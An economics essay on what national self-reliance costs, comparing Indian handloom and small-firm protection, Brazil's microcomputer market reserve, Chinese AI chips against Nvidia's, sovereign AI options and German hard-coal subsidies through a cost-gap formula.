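By the 1920s Mohandas Gandhi, the leader of the Indian independence movement, was urging Indians to boycott foreign cloth and go back to spinning yarn by hand, and to spin every day. The yarn would be woven by hand into cloth called khadi. Gandhi wanted villages to grow their own food and make their own cloth, partly because the trade in British cloth gave Britain a reason to hold on to India, and partly because he thought people who could clothe themselves would be harder to rule.

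Gandhi's economic argument for khadi was that spinning made use of idle time, and he did not claim that the cloth was cheaper. Farm workers had little to do for several months of the year, and a spinning wheel cost almost nothing, so even very low earnings from spinning were a gain. When no paid work is available, the cost gap can fall below 1, and making the cloth is then the better choice however fast the mills are.

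The argument has limits, because khadi took many hours to make. At Buchanan Hamilton's rate of 100 hours a pound, two and a half pounds of cotton per person would take 250 hours of spinning a year. If half the population worked 3,000 hours a year each, spinning would use about a sixth of the country's working time, not counting weaving. In a poor farming country, people could do much of this spinning in idle months. As other work becomes available, those hours cost them more in lost earnings.

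Khadi spinners were poorly paid from the start. In 1935 Gandhi pressed the All-India Spinners' Association, which organised much of the khadi trade, to pay them something closer to a living wage, even though this made the cloth more expensive. Khadi producers have faced the same choice ever since, because spinners produce so little per hour that either they earn very little or someone else has to make up the difference.

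### Subsidies and the handloom law

After independence in 1947, the government took on much of that cost. Parliament created a commission for khadi and village industries in 1956. For decades the government reimbursed shops that sold khadi at a discount. In 2010 it replaced this rebate with a payment equal to a fifth of the value of production, shared among artisans, producers and sellers. Public offices also bought khadi, and until the end of 2021 India's flag code required the national flag to be hand-spun and hand-woven.

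These payments obscure khadi's true price premium, because shop customers pay only part of the extra cost. Khadi also differs from mill cloth in texture and design, so it often has no machine-made equivalent to compare it with. Even khadi now depends on machines, since many of its spinners use cotton that factories have cleaned and drawn into loose strands.

Weavers using mill yarn got a different kind of protection. Since 1950 Indian governments have reserved certain kinds of cloth for hand looms, at first through orders under general controls on textiles and essential goods. After opponents repeatedly challenged the orders in court, India's Parliament put the policy in a separate law, the *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*. V. P. Singh, the minister who signed the bill's statement of reasons, conceded that "inherent technological constraints" put hand looms at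 a disadvantage in the open market, but he thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a reliable way to sell the cloth.

The law lets the government list articles that nobody may weave on a power loom. Manufacturers already making a newly listed article get three months to stop. Since June 2026, offenders have faced up to three months in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or both. A court can also order them to forfeit the looms. The government can exempt power looms that weave for export if hand weavers cannot meet foreign demand.

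Officials had shortened the list of reserved articles from 22 to 11 by 1996, according to the Ministry of Textiles' *Report of sub-committee for the issue of amendment of definition of "Handloom"* (2013). Spending on enforcement looks small beside other support. In one recent year the government spent about 62 million rupees on protecting handlooms and implementing the law, and about 1.6 billion on supplying raw materials, mainly yarn. The raw-material spending came to about 450 rupees per person in the sector, roughly a day's earnings, but raw-material supply is only one of several support schemes.

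Hand looms have nevertheless lost most of the market. In the early 1830s they wove nearly all the cloth that Indians wore. By 1880–81 Indian producers of every kind, including the new mills, supplied only about 42% of it. According to official statements, hand looms made around 15% of India's cloth in the mid-2010s. These measures differ, so the size of the decline is approximate. India also makes far more cloth in total now, so hand looms may still weave at least as much as they did in Gandhi's day.

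The sector still employs more than 3.5 million weavers and allied workers, nearly 72% of them women, according to *Handloom weaving the future of Viksit Bharat* (Singh, 2026). Giriraj Singh, the textiles minister, mostly promotes their cloth as something machines don't make, pointing to regional designs such as Banarasi silk and a mark certifying that cloth is hand-woven. A buyer who wants that won't switch to a power-loom copy just because it is cheaper. Electricity from a human-run power station would have no such appeal, since nobody can tell it apart from other electricity.

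Weavers' earnings remain low. In August 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau reported that weavers who got help with building worksheds earned 465 rupees a day, about five dollars, up from 328. Their daily earnings rose by 42%, but their working hours rose by 60% and their daily output by 53%, so pay per hour fell by about a tenth and output per hour fell slightly. The worksheds seem to have helped people weave for more hours, which is useful if they had no better work, but they didn't make the weaving more productive. Electronic jacquards, which use digital controls to lift individual threads, raised daily output by 55%, but they also mechanize part of the weaver's job.

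### Reserving products for small firms

The cost of protecting handloom cloth is hard to measure because the law that protects it is still in force, so there is no unprotected industry to compare it with. India's wider policy of reserving products for small manufacturers is a better test of what protection costs, because the government later abolished it.

The policy reserved 47 products for small factories in 1967 and more than 1,000 by 1996, including bricks and shopping bags. Its supporters hoped that small factories would employ more people. From 1999, only factories with no more than 10 million rupees (around $200,000) of plant and machinery could freely make reserved products. Larger firms that already made them could continue but not expand, unless they exported most of their output. *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas,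 2014) illustrates how low the limit was with an estimate that an efficient shirt factory needs 500 sewing machines. Indian factories making shirts for the home market had about 20.

After India allowed more imports in 1991, small firms had to compete with foreign goods from factories of any size. The policy barred large Indian firms from making the listed products even though foreigners could sell them in India, which was one reason the government reconsidered. It began removing products from the list in earnest in 1997 and removed the last in 2015.

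*In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) followed about 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007. Because products came off the list in different years, the study could compare factories whose products had lost protection with those whose products had not. Factories that moved into a newly opened product increased their output by 26% and their workforce by nearly 8%. Small factories that had made the product under protection cut both by almost 6%. Existing factories just under the size limit increased their investment most, which suggests that the limit had been holding them back.

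Total employment went up, contrary to what the policy's supporters would have expected. Districts that had relied more on reserved products saw faster job growth once the protection ended. For a district with average exposure, the gain was about 6%. Martin and colleagues checked whether workers had been pushed into unregistered workshops and found no sign of it. Small factories fared worse, so the policy had protected them, but it had not created jobs overall.

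García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas estimated the lost output with a model of the Indian economy in 2001. In the model, abolishing the reservations raised output per worker by 123% in the reserved industries, 6.8% in manufacturing and 2% in the whole economy. The national figure is small because reserved goods made up 4% of GDP, and because the best managers could avoid the restriction by running firms in other industries.

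These numbers fit the formula for a fixed quantity of an input, a(1 − 1/g). With a home resource share (a) of 4% and a cost gap (g) of 2.23, the loss is 2.2% of income. The close match is partly luck, since the model also includes effects that the formula leaves out, such as more expensive machinery discouraging investment across the economy. Still, the example shows that a country can more than halve an industry's productivity with little loss of national income.

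The 123% is the least certain of the three estimates. In Martin and colleagues' data, employment in newly opened products rose by about 50% and output by about 35%, so output per worker fell. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the model compares economies that have fully adjusted, while the factory data cover at most a few years after each change. Martin and colleagues also had to divide each factory's workers among its products by revenue. Still, the data don't directly support a doubling of productivity. Martin and colleagues remark that their 6% rise in employment is close to the model's 6.8% rise in manufacturing output per worker, but this is weak evidence for the model because a factory can hire more people without each of them producing more.

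Buyers gained better quality when protection ended, which output figures can fail to show. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2025), in *Removing Small-Scale Reservations and Quality Upgradation*, estimated the quality of each product from how much of it customers bought at a given price. After protection ended, existing producers improved their quality, especially the large and productive ones. Prices hardly changed on average, so customers got better goods for the same money, a gain that prices alone would not show.

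Both policies limited how people could produce, but the productivity gaps were very different. A small factory could use the same kinds of machines as a large one, just fewer of them. A rule that kept AI out of production altogether would be closer to the handloom law, and the productivity gap would probably be much wider than 2.23.

### Keeping only the last stage

In 1985 Parliament defined a handloom as any loom not worked by power. The definition doesn't cover yarn, so a weaver can buy every thread from a fully mechanised mill and still have the law's protection. The state helps weavers get mill yarn. Its raw material scheme has supplied about 50 million kilograms of yarn to some 540,000 weavers, and Indian rules require spinning mills to pack a minimum share of their yarn in hanks, the loose coils that hand weavers use.

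Protecting hand weaving alone is far cheaper than protecting the whole process, because spinning, the stage with the widest productivity gap, is left to machines. Protecting weaving has kept millions of people in work and preserved skills that would be hard to recover from books. It may be enough if the aim is to preserve jobs or a craft.

Weaving mill yarn by hand does much less for a community that worries about being cut off. The yarn scheme supplies an average of 92 kilograms per weaver. If that is a year's supply and all of it is cotton, a hand spinner working at Buchanan Hamilton's rate would need almost seven years to make it. The country would therefore need about seven full-time hand spinners for every weaver who lost access to mill yarn, and would have to find and train nearly all of them. Until then, most of the looms would stand idle, much as factories in Gaza shrank when they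 could not get imported materials. A stock of yarn would keep the looms running for a while.

A human-run bakery that gets its flour from AI-run mills, or a human-run software firm that assembles code from AI-run suppliers, would be dependent in the same way. How much this matters depends partly on who controls the earlier stages of production. India's spinning mills operate under Indian law, so the government can order them to serve hand weavers. A community that bought its flour or code from AI-run firms abroad could not give them such an order, and it might struggle to enforce one even on domestic ones if they produced most of what it needed.

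## Home-made computers in Brazil and home-made AI chips in China

Spinning machines took decades to pull far ahead of the spinning wheel, but computers improve so fast that a country making its own has to improve them quickly to avoid falling further behind. Brazil tried to make its own microcomputers from 1977 until the early 1990s. China is now trying to make its own chips for training and running AI models, partly by choice and partly because the United States restricts what Chinese firms can buy.

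### Brazil's market reserve

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. Brazil had protected other industries before, but this time the government wanted the country to master the technology, so it shut foreign companies out almost completely. The American manufacturers IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign company could make microcomputers there. In 1984 Congress passed a law establishing the market reserve for eight years. Over time the protection spread to many other data-processing devices and their parts.

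Brazilian firms made about 600 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 150,000 in 1985. All were copies of well-known designs, mostly American, that Brazilian engineers had reverse-engineered. The firms imported their chips but had to buy many other parts at home, where components such as transistors and capacitors cost two to five times the world price. Protecting the component makers thus made Brazilian computers more expensive without making the country independent. The factories could not have built computers without imported chips, just as most Indian hand weavers could not work without mill yarn.

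### Comparing computers of different years

A computer sold in 1990 was a different product from one sold in 1984, so a simple comparison of their prices would miss most of the improvement. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, dealt with this by estimating what buyers paid for each feature. They collected the prices of 513 Brazilian models that the newspaper Folha de São Paulo had published between October 1984 and July 1992, and fitted an equation of this form:

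log(price) = value of the features + effect of the model's age + effect of the quarter

The features included memory, disk space and the type of processor. Doubling the memory raised the price by about 28%. The effect of the quarter is what remains after accounting for features and age. If it falls by 0.05 from one quarter to the next, a computer with the same features has become about 5% cheaper. Economists call the result a hedonic price index.

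In dollars, Brazilian prices adjusted in this way fell by 4.6% a quarter from 1984 to 1990, or about 17% a year. Luzio and Greenstein used a similar study of American computers to estimate that the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost 53% of its Brazilian price in the United States. They concluded that, over the whole period, a similar computer cost 70 to 100% more in Brazil, and Brazilian producers were three to five years behind. In 1985, Brazilians were paying about what Americans had paid for the same performance in mid-1981.

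It is less clear whether Brazil was catching up. In the 1993 version of the study, American prices rise from 53% of Brazilian ones in 1984 to 79% in 1988, which would mean the gap was narrowing. But in the same version, the time lag grows to more than five years by 1990. The dollar comparisons also depend on the official exchange rate, which the government froze for months in 1986 and again in 1989. In the published version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) concluded that Brazil's industry advanced rapidly but more slowly than its potential foreign competitors.

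### Turning a time lag into a cost gap

Suppose outside prices fall by a fraction d every year. Then n years ago they were 1/(1 − d)^n times what they are now. A home producer who is n years behind charges today what outsiders charged then, so the cost gap is:

g = 1/(1 − d)^n

If outside prices fall by 20% a year, for example, a producer three years behind has a g of 1/0.8³, or about 2.

| Yearly fall in outside prices | 1 year behind | 3 years behind | 5 years behind | 10 years behind |
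|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 35 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |

Brazil's lag of three to five years is consistent with its price gap of 1.7 to 2.0 if American prices were falling by 10 to 21% a year. If they were falling faster, the lag implies a larger gap than the direct comparison of prices does. The formula also assumes that prices equal costs, but a protected firm with few competitors can charge more than its costs.

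A country that stays a fixed number of years behind has a constant g as long as d doesn't change. Its buyers get the same improvements as everyone else, a few years late. If home prices fall more slowly than outside prices, the gap compounds. For example, if home prices fall by 20% a year and outside prices by 25%, g grows by about 7% a year and doubles in 11 years.

The gap grows much faster if home producers stop improving, because n then rises by one every year. If outside prices fell by 20% a year, a home producer who started level would have a g of 9 after ten years and 87 after twenty. Brazil avoided this by copying American designs. Human-run firms could copy better seeds or cheaper solar panels from AI-run firms, so how fast they fell behind would depend on how much of the AI-run firms' progress came from replacing people with AI.

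### Who paid for the reserve

Luzio and Greenstein estimated what buyers lost from how much they overpaid and how many more computers they would have bought at American prices. As a share of spending on Brazilian microcomputers, the loss is:

loss ÷ spending = k(1 + k·e/2), where k = 1 − 1/g

Here e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Its value, 1.5, comes from American data. In 1984, when k was 0.47, buyers overpaid by 47% of what they spent, and including the purchases that high prices prevented raised the loss to 63%. By 1988 the loss had fallen to 24%. The average loss over the five years was 33% of spending in the 1993 version of the paper and nearly 20% in the published version.

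Even the higher estimate never exceeded about 0.1% of Brazil's annual national product, because microcomputers were a small part of the economy. In the loss formulas, g was close to 2 but a was tiny. Luzio and Greenstein think they underestimated the loss to buyers, since they didn't count the benefits that better computers would have brought to the businesses using them. But part of what buyers lost went to Brazilian producers as extra revenue, so it was not a loss to the country as a whole.

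Large companies and public offices paid most of the cost, because inspectors could easily raid them. Small buyers mostly bought from smugglers, even though they then had to rely on illegal repair services. One estimate put smuggled machines at 65% of the personal computer market by 1991.

The reserve also held back industries that used electronics to make other things. Car makers and other exporters needed computer-controlled machine tools to compete abroad, and many people came to see the policy as an obstacle to productivity. The United States also objected and opened a trade investigation in 1985. By the end of the decade the policy had little popular support. Fernando Collor promised during his presidential campaign to phase out the protection by the end of 1992, and began doing so after taking office in 1990.

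The industry changed before protection had fully ended. Buyers put off purchases because they expected imports soon, and Brazilian firms cut prices sharply and dropped their least efficient products. In dollars, quality-adjusted prices fell by 15% a quarter after 1990, three times as fast as before. In inflation-adjusted Brazilian money, the decline sped up less, from 6.6% to 9.4% a quarter. The quick response suggests that some of the gap had come from weak competition rather than a lack of technical skill.

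The main defence of the policy is that it built skills and businesses that Brazil would not otherwise have had. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits Brazilian officials with drawing national banks and industrial groups into the industry, encouraging home-grown technical ability and limiting the influence of multinationals for more than a decade. But Batista (2010), in *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil*, gives electronics as an example of why Brazil has a "dreadful" reputation for policies that favour particular industries.

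Brazilian engineers were skilled enough to copy each new generation of American computers within a few years. But many lost their jobs when the protection ended, and most of those who stayed became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. If the aim was an industry that could survive without protection, the policy failed. The policy might look better if foreign suppliers had cut Brazil off in the 1980s, but the factories would still have needed imported chips.

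### How far Chinese AI chips trail Nvidia's

China's AI developers are trying to keep up with foreign technology that is improving faster than the technology Brazil faced. The leading AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compared Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's B300.

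| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak calculations per second, per chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion | 6.75 |
| Price per chip | about $20,000 | about $40,000 | 2 |
| Peak calculations per dollar | | | 3.4 |
| Memory speed per dollar | | | 1 |
| Chips produced (all AI models) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 |
| Total computing power produced | | | about 25 |

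The $20,000 price for the Ascend 950 is an assumption, because no authoritative figure exists. The cost gap also depends on the task. When a model reads a long document, it mostly needs fast calculation, for which g would be about 3.4. Memory speed matters more when the model writes an answer one word at a time, and the two chips cost about the same relative to their memory speed. In practice the gap is probably wider on both measures, because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of its chips' capacity.

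The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind. Under the lag formula, a g of 3.4 after four years corresponds to outside prices falling by 26% a year.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of this work, Somala and Bye (2026) expect the lag to stay at around four years until 2030. But Epoch AI expects the gap in performance per chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects a similar rise, from five times to seventeen. A fixed lag produces a wider gap when the leader improves faster. Over four years, improvement of about 61% a year produces a gap of 6.75 times, while doubling every year produces a gap of about 17.5 times.

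Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips closely enough to work almost as a single machine, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans systems of 8,192. It has also moved up the schedule for its next chips by several quarters, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

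Supply is a bigger problem than price. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has been using foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, along with slower Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the processors themselves. It estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions a year if their most advanced plants made nothing else, but that would not solve the memory shortage.

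In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The loss formulas assume that home producers can make as much as people want at a constant cost. When they can't, the price of a chip understates the loss, because some buyers can't get chips at that price.

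### What Chinese labs lose without foreign chips

Chinese AI companies have partly avoided the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to restrict this by requiring licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

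If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases would halve the company's rate of progress, and it would fall another six months behind every year. A lag of that size costs more in AI than it did in microcomputers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer using year-old methods would need 2.8 times as much computing power to train an equally capable model, and one using four-year-old methods would need 64 times as much. Better chips would widen the cost gap further.

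These figures are probably too pessimistic for Chinese labs, which publish and read research and have strong engineers of their own. A shortage of chips also gives them a reason to use fewer. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model, GLM-5.4, match models about three or four times its size.

Chinese labs could lose access to distillation as well as chips. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Part of Z.AI's delay came from American companies' growing success in preventing this. Distillation helps Chinese labs in roughly the way that copying American designs helped Brazilian computer makers. Without it, the labs would have to discover more for themselves, and their lag could grow even if they had enough chips.

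DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, has gone furthest in switching to domestic hardware. It now runs its models on Chinese chips, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, although accounts differ on what it used to train them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They consider Huawei's software already mature, whereas Epoch AI thinks it is far less mature than Nvidia's. If Shan and Patel are right about the software, the cost gap in practice may be closer to the theoretical gap.

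### Imposed and chosen self-reliance

Brazil chose to make its own computers even though foreign companies were eager to sell to it. China is making its own AI chips partly because the United States bars it from buying Nvidia's best chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines. But the Chinese government also wants domestic suppliers for their own sake, and The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as leading the country's drive for self-sufficiency in critical technologies. Shan and Patel also mention both external and internal pressure to build a fully Chinese system.

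The distinction changes what the cost gap measures. A lab that buys Ascend chips when it could legally have bought better value from Nvidia bears a cost of self-reliance. If Nvidia can't sell to the lab, the Ascend chips reduce a loss that the American government has caused. The delay at Moonshot would result from losing access, and it would presumably be longer if Huawei had never made AI chips.

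It is hard to divide China's losses between American restrictions and Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips. The United States approved sales of the H200, an older but still capable Nvidia chip, in December 2025, so Chinese buyers have had some legal alternatives. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Those sales could reflect either cause, or buyers' fear that Washington will change its policy again.

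A government also has more room to change course when it has chosen self-reliance than when other countries have imposed it. Collor could end Brazil's market reserve by letting imports in. China could relax its own preference for domestic chips, but it can't lift American export controls, which guarantee customers for Huawei whether or not the Chinese government protects it.

A country can choose to make its own version of a technology, and that choice can soften the blow if foreign supply is later cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. European governments paid for theirs even though they were American allies.

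### Which parts of AI smaller countries can afford

Many governments had a similar worry about AI in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI company, to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

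Few countries could replace such models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. They think only the United States and China are on a credible path to building leading models independently. Even those two depend on foreign suppliers for parts of the chip-making process.

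Running a data centre domestically is much more affordable. The World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) applies a version of Ricardo's trade model to computing power in 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and every country buys it at world prices. Electricity prices and climate affect only the remainder, so production costs differ by 12 to 20% between countries. With a g of at most 1.2, a country that hosted all its own computing would lose at most about 17% of its spending on computing.

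Other costs can exceed this difference. An operator in a developing country may have to pay far more to borrow than a large American cloud company. In Lokshin's model, borrowing costs ten percentage points higher add about $0.29 to the cost of each hour of chip use, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Foreign customers may also not trust the country with their data. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model, but it has almost no foreign investment in data centres. Distrust matters less to a government that only wants to serve its own offices and hospitals, though it would still have to pay the higher borrowing costs.

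The cost gap is low only because the country imports the hardware. It would be self-reliant for only the last 10% of the data centre's cost. According to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* also argues that the "sovereign" computing American companies sell abroad is less secure than a country's own supply of food or energy, because it needs continued maintenance and new models.

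In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) argues that governments should ask which layers and uses of AI are worth paying to control. Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost estimates for a country starting with little AI capacity illustrate the choices.

| What the country does itself | Rough cost | What it still gets from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trains leading models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips |
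| Runs existing models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Chips and models |
| Adapts open models to its languages and needs | Under ten million per model | Chips and models |
| Tests models and trains specialists | Tens of millions a year | Models |

These layers work together, so a country can waste money by buying only one. In the planning model of *Sovereign AI* (2025), spending on AI models gives a country little control over them if it lacks data or computing power.

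Allas compares self-reliance to insurance. Suppose a country spends 1% of its income on computing each year, and hosting it at home costs 20% more, so the premium is 0.2% of income a year. If home hosting would prevent a loss of 5% of income in any year when foreigners cut off their services, it pays for itself when the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year. These figures are invented, and the 5% is the hardest to estimate. Allas thinks people often overestimate such losses because they overlook substitutes, other suppliers and older technology that would work less well. Home production can also be useful without a crisis, by building skills and bargaining power.

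For AI, the older technology could be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No foreign government can switch off a copy already on a country's own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is one of the most capable open-weight models. In tests by British and American government institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. K3 would be a useful fallback for many tasks, but a weak defence against attackers with better models.

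Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, so American chip controls could also weaken the fallback for everyone else. If Moonshot released major models half as often, countries that relied on them would also wait longer for each improvement. These countries could pool their money to train their own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle-sized powers can keep some independence by acting together, though none could match the United States or China on its own. But they would still need to import the chips. Chips already in their data centres would keep working after a cut-off, but their systems would fall further behind each year until they could buy or make new chips.

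## German hard coal, given up in 2018

German governments supported hard coal mining from a sales crisis in 1958 until the last mine closed in December 2018. Hard coal is the black coal that power stations and steelworks burn. Lignite is a softer brown coal that German companies dig from open pits without subsidies. Hard coal mining employed about 600,000 people at its peak in 1957. For at least the last three decades of mining, German hard coal cost three to four times as much as imported coal, a wider gap than Brazil's in computers.

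### Why deep mines fell behind

German hard coal lies 700 to 1,500 metres down in seams about 1.6 metres thick, as Sinn (2001) pointed out in *Save our Coal!*. In Montana and Wyoming, companies can dig coal from open pits, in beds up to 30 metres thick. Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt (2006) report that all the coal mines in Colombia, Indonesia and Venezuela are open pits in *Eine Streitschrift zu den Argumentationslinien des Gesamtverbandes des deutschen Steinkohlenbergbaus*, a polemic against the German mining association. They also report that miners in the leading exporting countries each produced up to 16,000 tonnes a year, while European miners produced at most a twentieth of that.

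*Coal transition in Germany* (Brauers, Herpich and colleagues, 2018) reports that output per worker in German mines rose more than fourfold after 1950. But ocean freight became cheaper at the same time, and the European Commission's *Commission Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 1407/2002* (2007) gives this as the main reason parts of Europe's coal industry could no longer compete. Until then, distance had protected German miners much as it had protected Indian weavers. German mines also lost customers to cheap imported oil.

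German hard coal cost only three or four times as much as imported coal, even though open-pit mines abroad produced twenty times as much per miner. Output per miner leaves out the excavators, railways, ports and ships needed to dig that coal and bring it to Germany. For the same reason, an AI-run mine with hardly any workers would have an enormous lead in output per worker but a much smaller lead in cost.

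### The cost gap from the 1960s to 2018

The gap opened gradually. Neu, in *Subventionen ohne Ende*, dates the loss of competitiveness to 1958, Brauers and colleagues to 1964, and Frondel and colleagues to the early 1970s at the latest. Subsidies averaged only about €375 million a year from 1959 to 1968, spread over a very large output, so g was probably not far above 1. The oil crises of the 1970s did not make the mines competitive, because the price of imported coal stayed well below German costs. By the mid-1980s German coal cost three to four times as much as imported coal.

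| Date | German cost per tonne | Import price per tonne | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | | | a little above 1 |
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | | | 3–4 |
| 2001 (American coal) | about €168 | €42 | 4 |
| Early 2000s (mining company) | €143 | €36 | 4 |
| 2018 | €250 | €80 | 3.1 |

The figures for 2001 come from Sinn, an opponent of the subsidies. But the chairman of RAG, the company that controlled most German mining, gave almost the same ratio. European Sources Online quoted him as "happy" that the company had frozen its costs at €143.

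The 2018 figures are from Enerdata's *Germany closed its last black coal mine*. German costs had risen by about 75% since the early 2000s, while consumer prices had risen by about a quarter. This was probably because the remaining mines had to cover more of the industry's fixed costs as others closed. The cost gap still narrowed because the price of imports had more than doubled.

World prices could change g a lot even if nothing changed in German mines. Figures from Agora Energiewende's *Die Preise von Öl, Gas und Kohle sinken weiter, CO2-Zertifikate bleiben stabil* imply that import prices fell by about 40% between 2008 and 2016, which would raise g by two-thirds if German costs stayed constant.

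### How Germans paid the difference

Steelmakers and power companies bought German coal because they had agreed to in long-term contracts. Under the steel contract, signed in the 1960s, the mines sold steelmakers all the coke and coking coal they needed at the price of imports. Taxpayers covered the difference between that price and the mines' costs. This subsidy grew from €89 million in 1967 to more than €2 billion in 1989.

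Electricity customers paid for much of the coal that power stations burned. From 1974, West German power companies owed the government a levy, the *Kohlepfennig* ("coal penny"), which the law let them add to customers' bills. In a Saarland University teaching case, a customer refuses to pay DM 120 of the levy, loses in the local court and turns to the constitutional court.

On 11 October 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not collect the levy after 1995. It reasoned that a secure electricity supply benefits everyone, so the government should pay for it out of taxes. A government bill in the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umstellung der Steinkohleverstromung ab 1996* (1995), then moved the aid into the budget. The new rules limited aid per tonne to the difference between the average German cost and the import price. They also capped aid for power-station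 coal at DM 7.5 billion (€3.8 billion) in 1996 and DM 7 billion in 1997, according to the European Commission.

Total subsidies peaked at €6.7 billion in 1996, or about 0.35% of GDP. Since industrial buyers paid the world price, the sales subsidy almost directly measured the loss, a(1 − 1/g). Germany could afford a productivity gap, g, of 4 because coal's share of the country's resources, a, had become so small. Coal mining had made up about 4.5% of GDP in the mid-1960s. If it had still used 4.5% of the country's resources, a g of 4 would have cost about 3.4% of income.

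Estimates of the total cost differ mainly in what they include. Frondel and colleagues counted €128 billion from 1958 to 2005, not adjusted for inflation. Oei (2020) gives at least €330 billion, including indirect subsidies. By 2005 the yearly subsidy had fallen to €2.7 billion (Frondel and colleagues, *Hard Coal Subsidies*, 2007).

### Subsidy per job

| Date | Subsidy per year | Miners | Subsidy per job |
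|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–68 | €0.4 billion | 600,000 in 1957, 290,000 in 1967 | €600–1,300 |
| Mid-1990s | €5.5 billion (1989–98 average) | | about €51,000 (direct aid only) |
| 2001 | €3.7 billion | 66,000 | €56,000 |
| 2005 | €2.7 billion | 36,000 | €75,000 |
| 2007 | about €2.4 billion | 32,000 | about €75,000 |

The subsidy per job rose by a third between 2001 and 2005, although the total fell by more than a quarter. The reason is clear from how the measure works:

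subsidy per job = tonnes per miner × (cost per tonne − import price)

In the mid-2000s a German miner produced about 720 tonnes a year at a loss of about €107 a tonne, so each job required a subsidy of about €77,000 a year. When miners become more productive, each one produces more tonnes at a loss, so the subsidy per job can rise even as the industry becomes more efficient. The subsidy per job is therefore a poor guide to what self-reliance costs a country, and the subsidy as a share of national income is a better one.

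Subsidy per job is more useful for judging whether the government could have supported miners more cheaply. Neu calculated that direct aid per job alone was well above the average miner's income, so the government could have saved money by paying miners their full wages to stay at home.

The mining association replied that about 100,000 jobs depended on coal, which would lower the 2005 figure to €27,000 per job. It also argued that each euro of aid generated €1.60 of economic activity. Frondel and colleagues answered that even pointless work, such as digging up a good road and filling it in again, would generate economic activity.

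Unemployment gave the association a better argument. North Rhine-Westphalia, which contains the Ruhr coalfield, had about a million people out of work in 2006. If a miner would otherwise have been idle, keeping him in the mine cost the country less than his wage, much as Gandhi argued about farm workers in the idle months. But that argument can't justify hiring new miners for half a century. Sinn pointed out that the industry could have shrunk without dismissing anyone if it had stopped recruiting.

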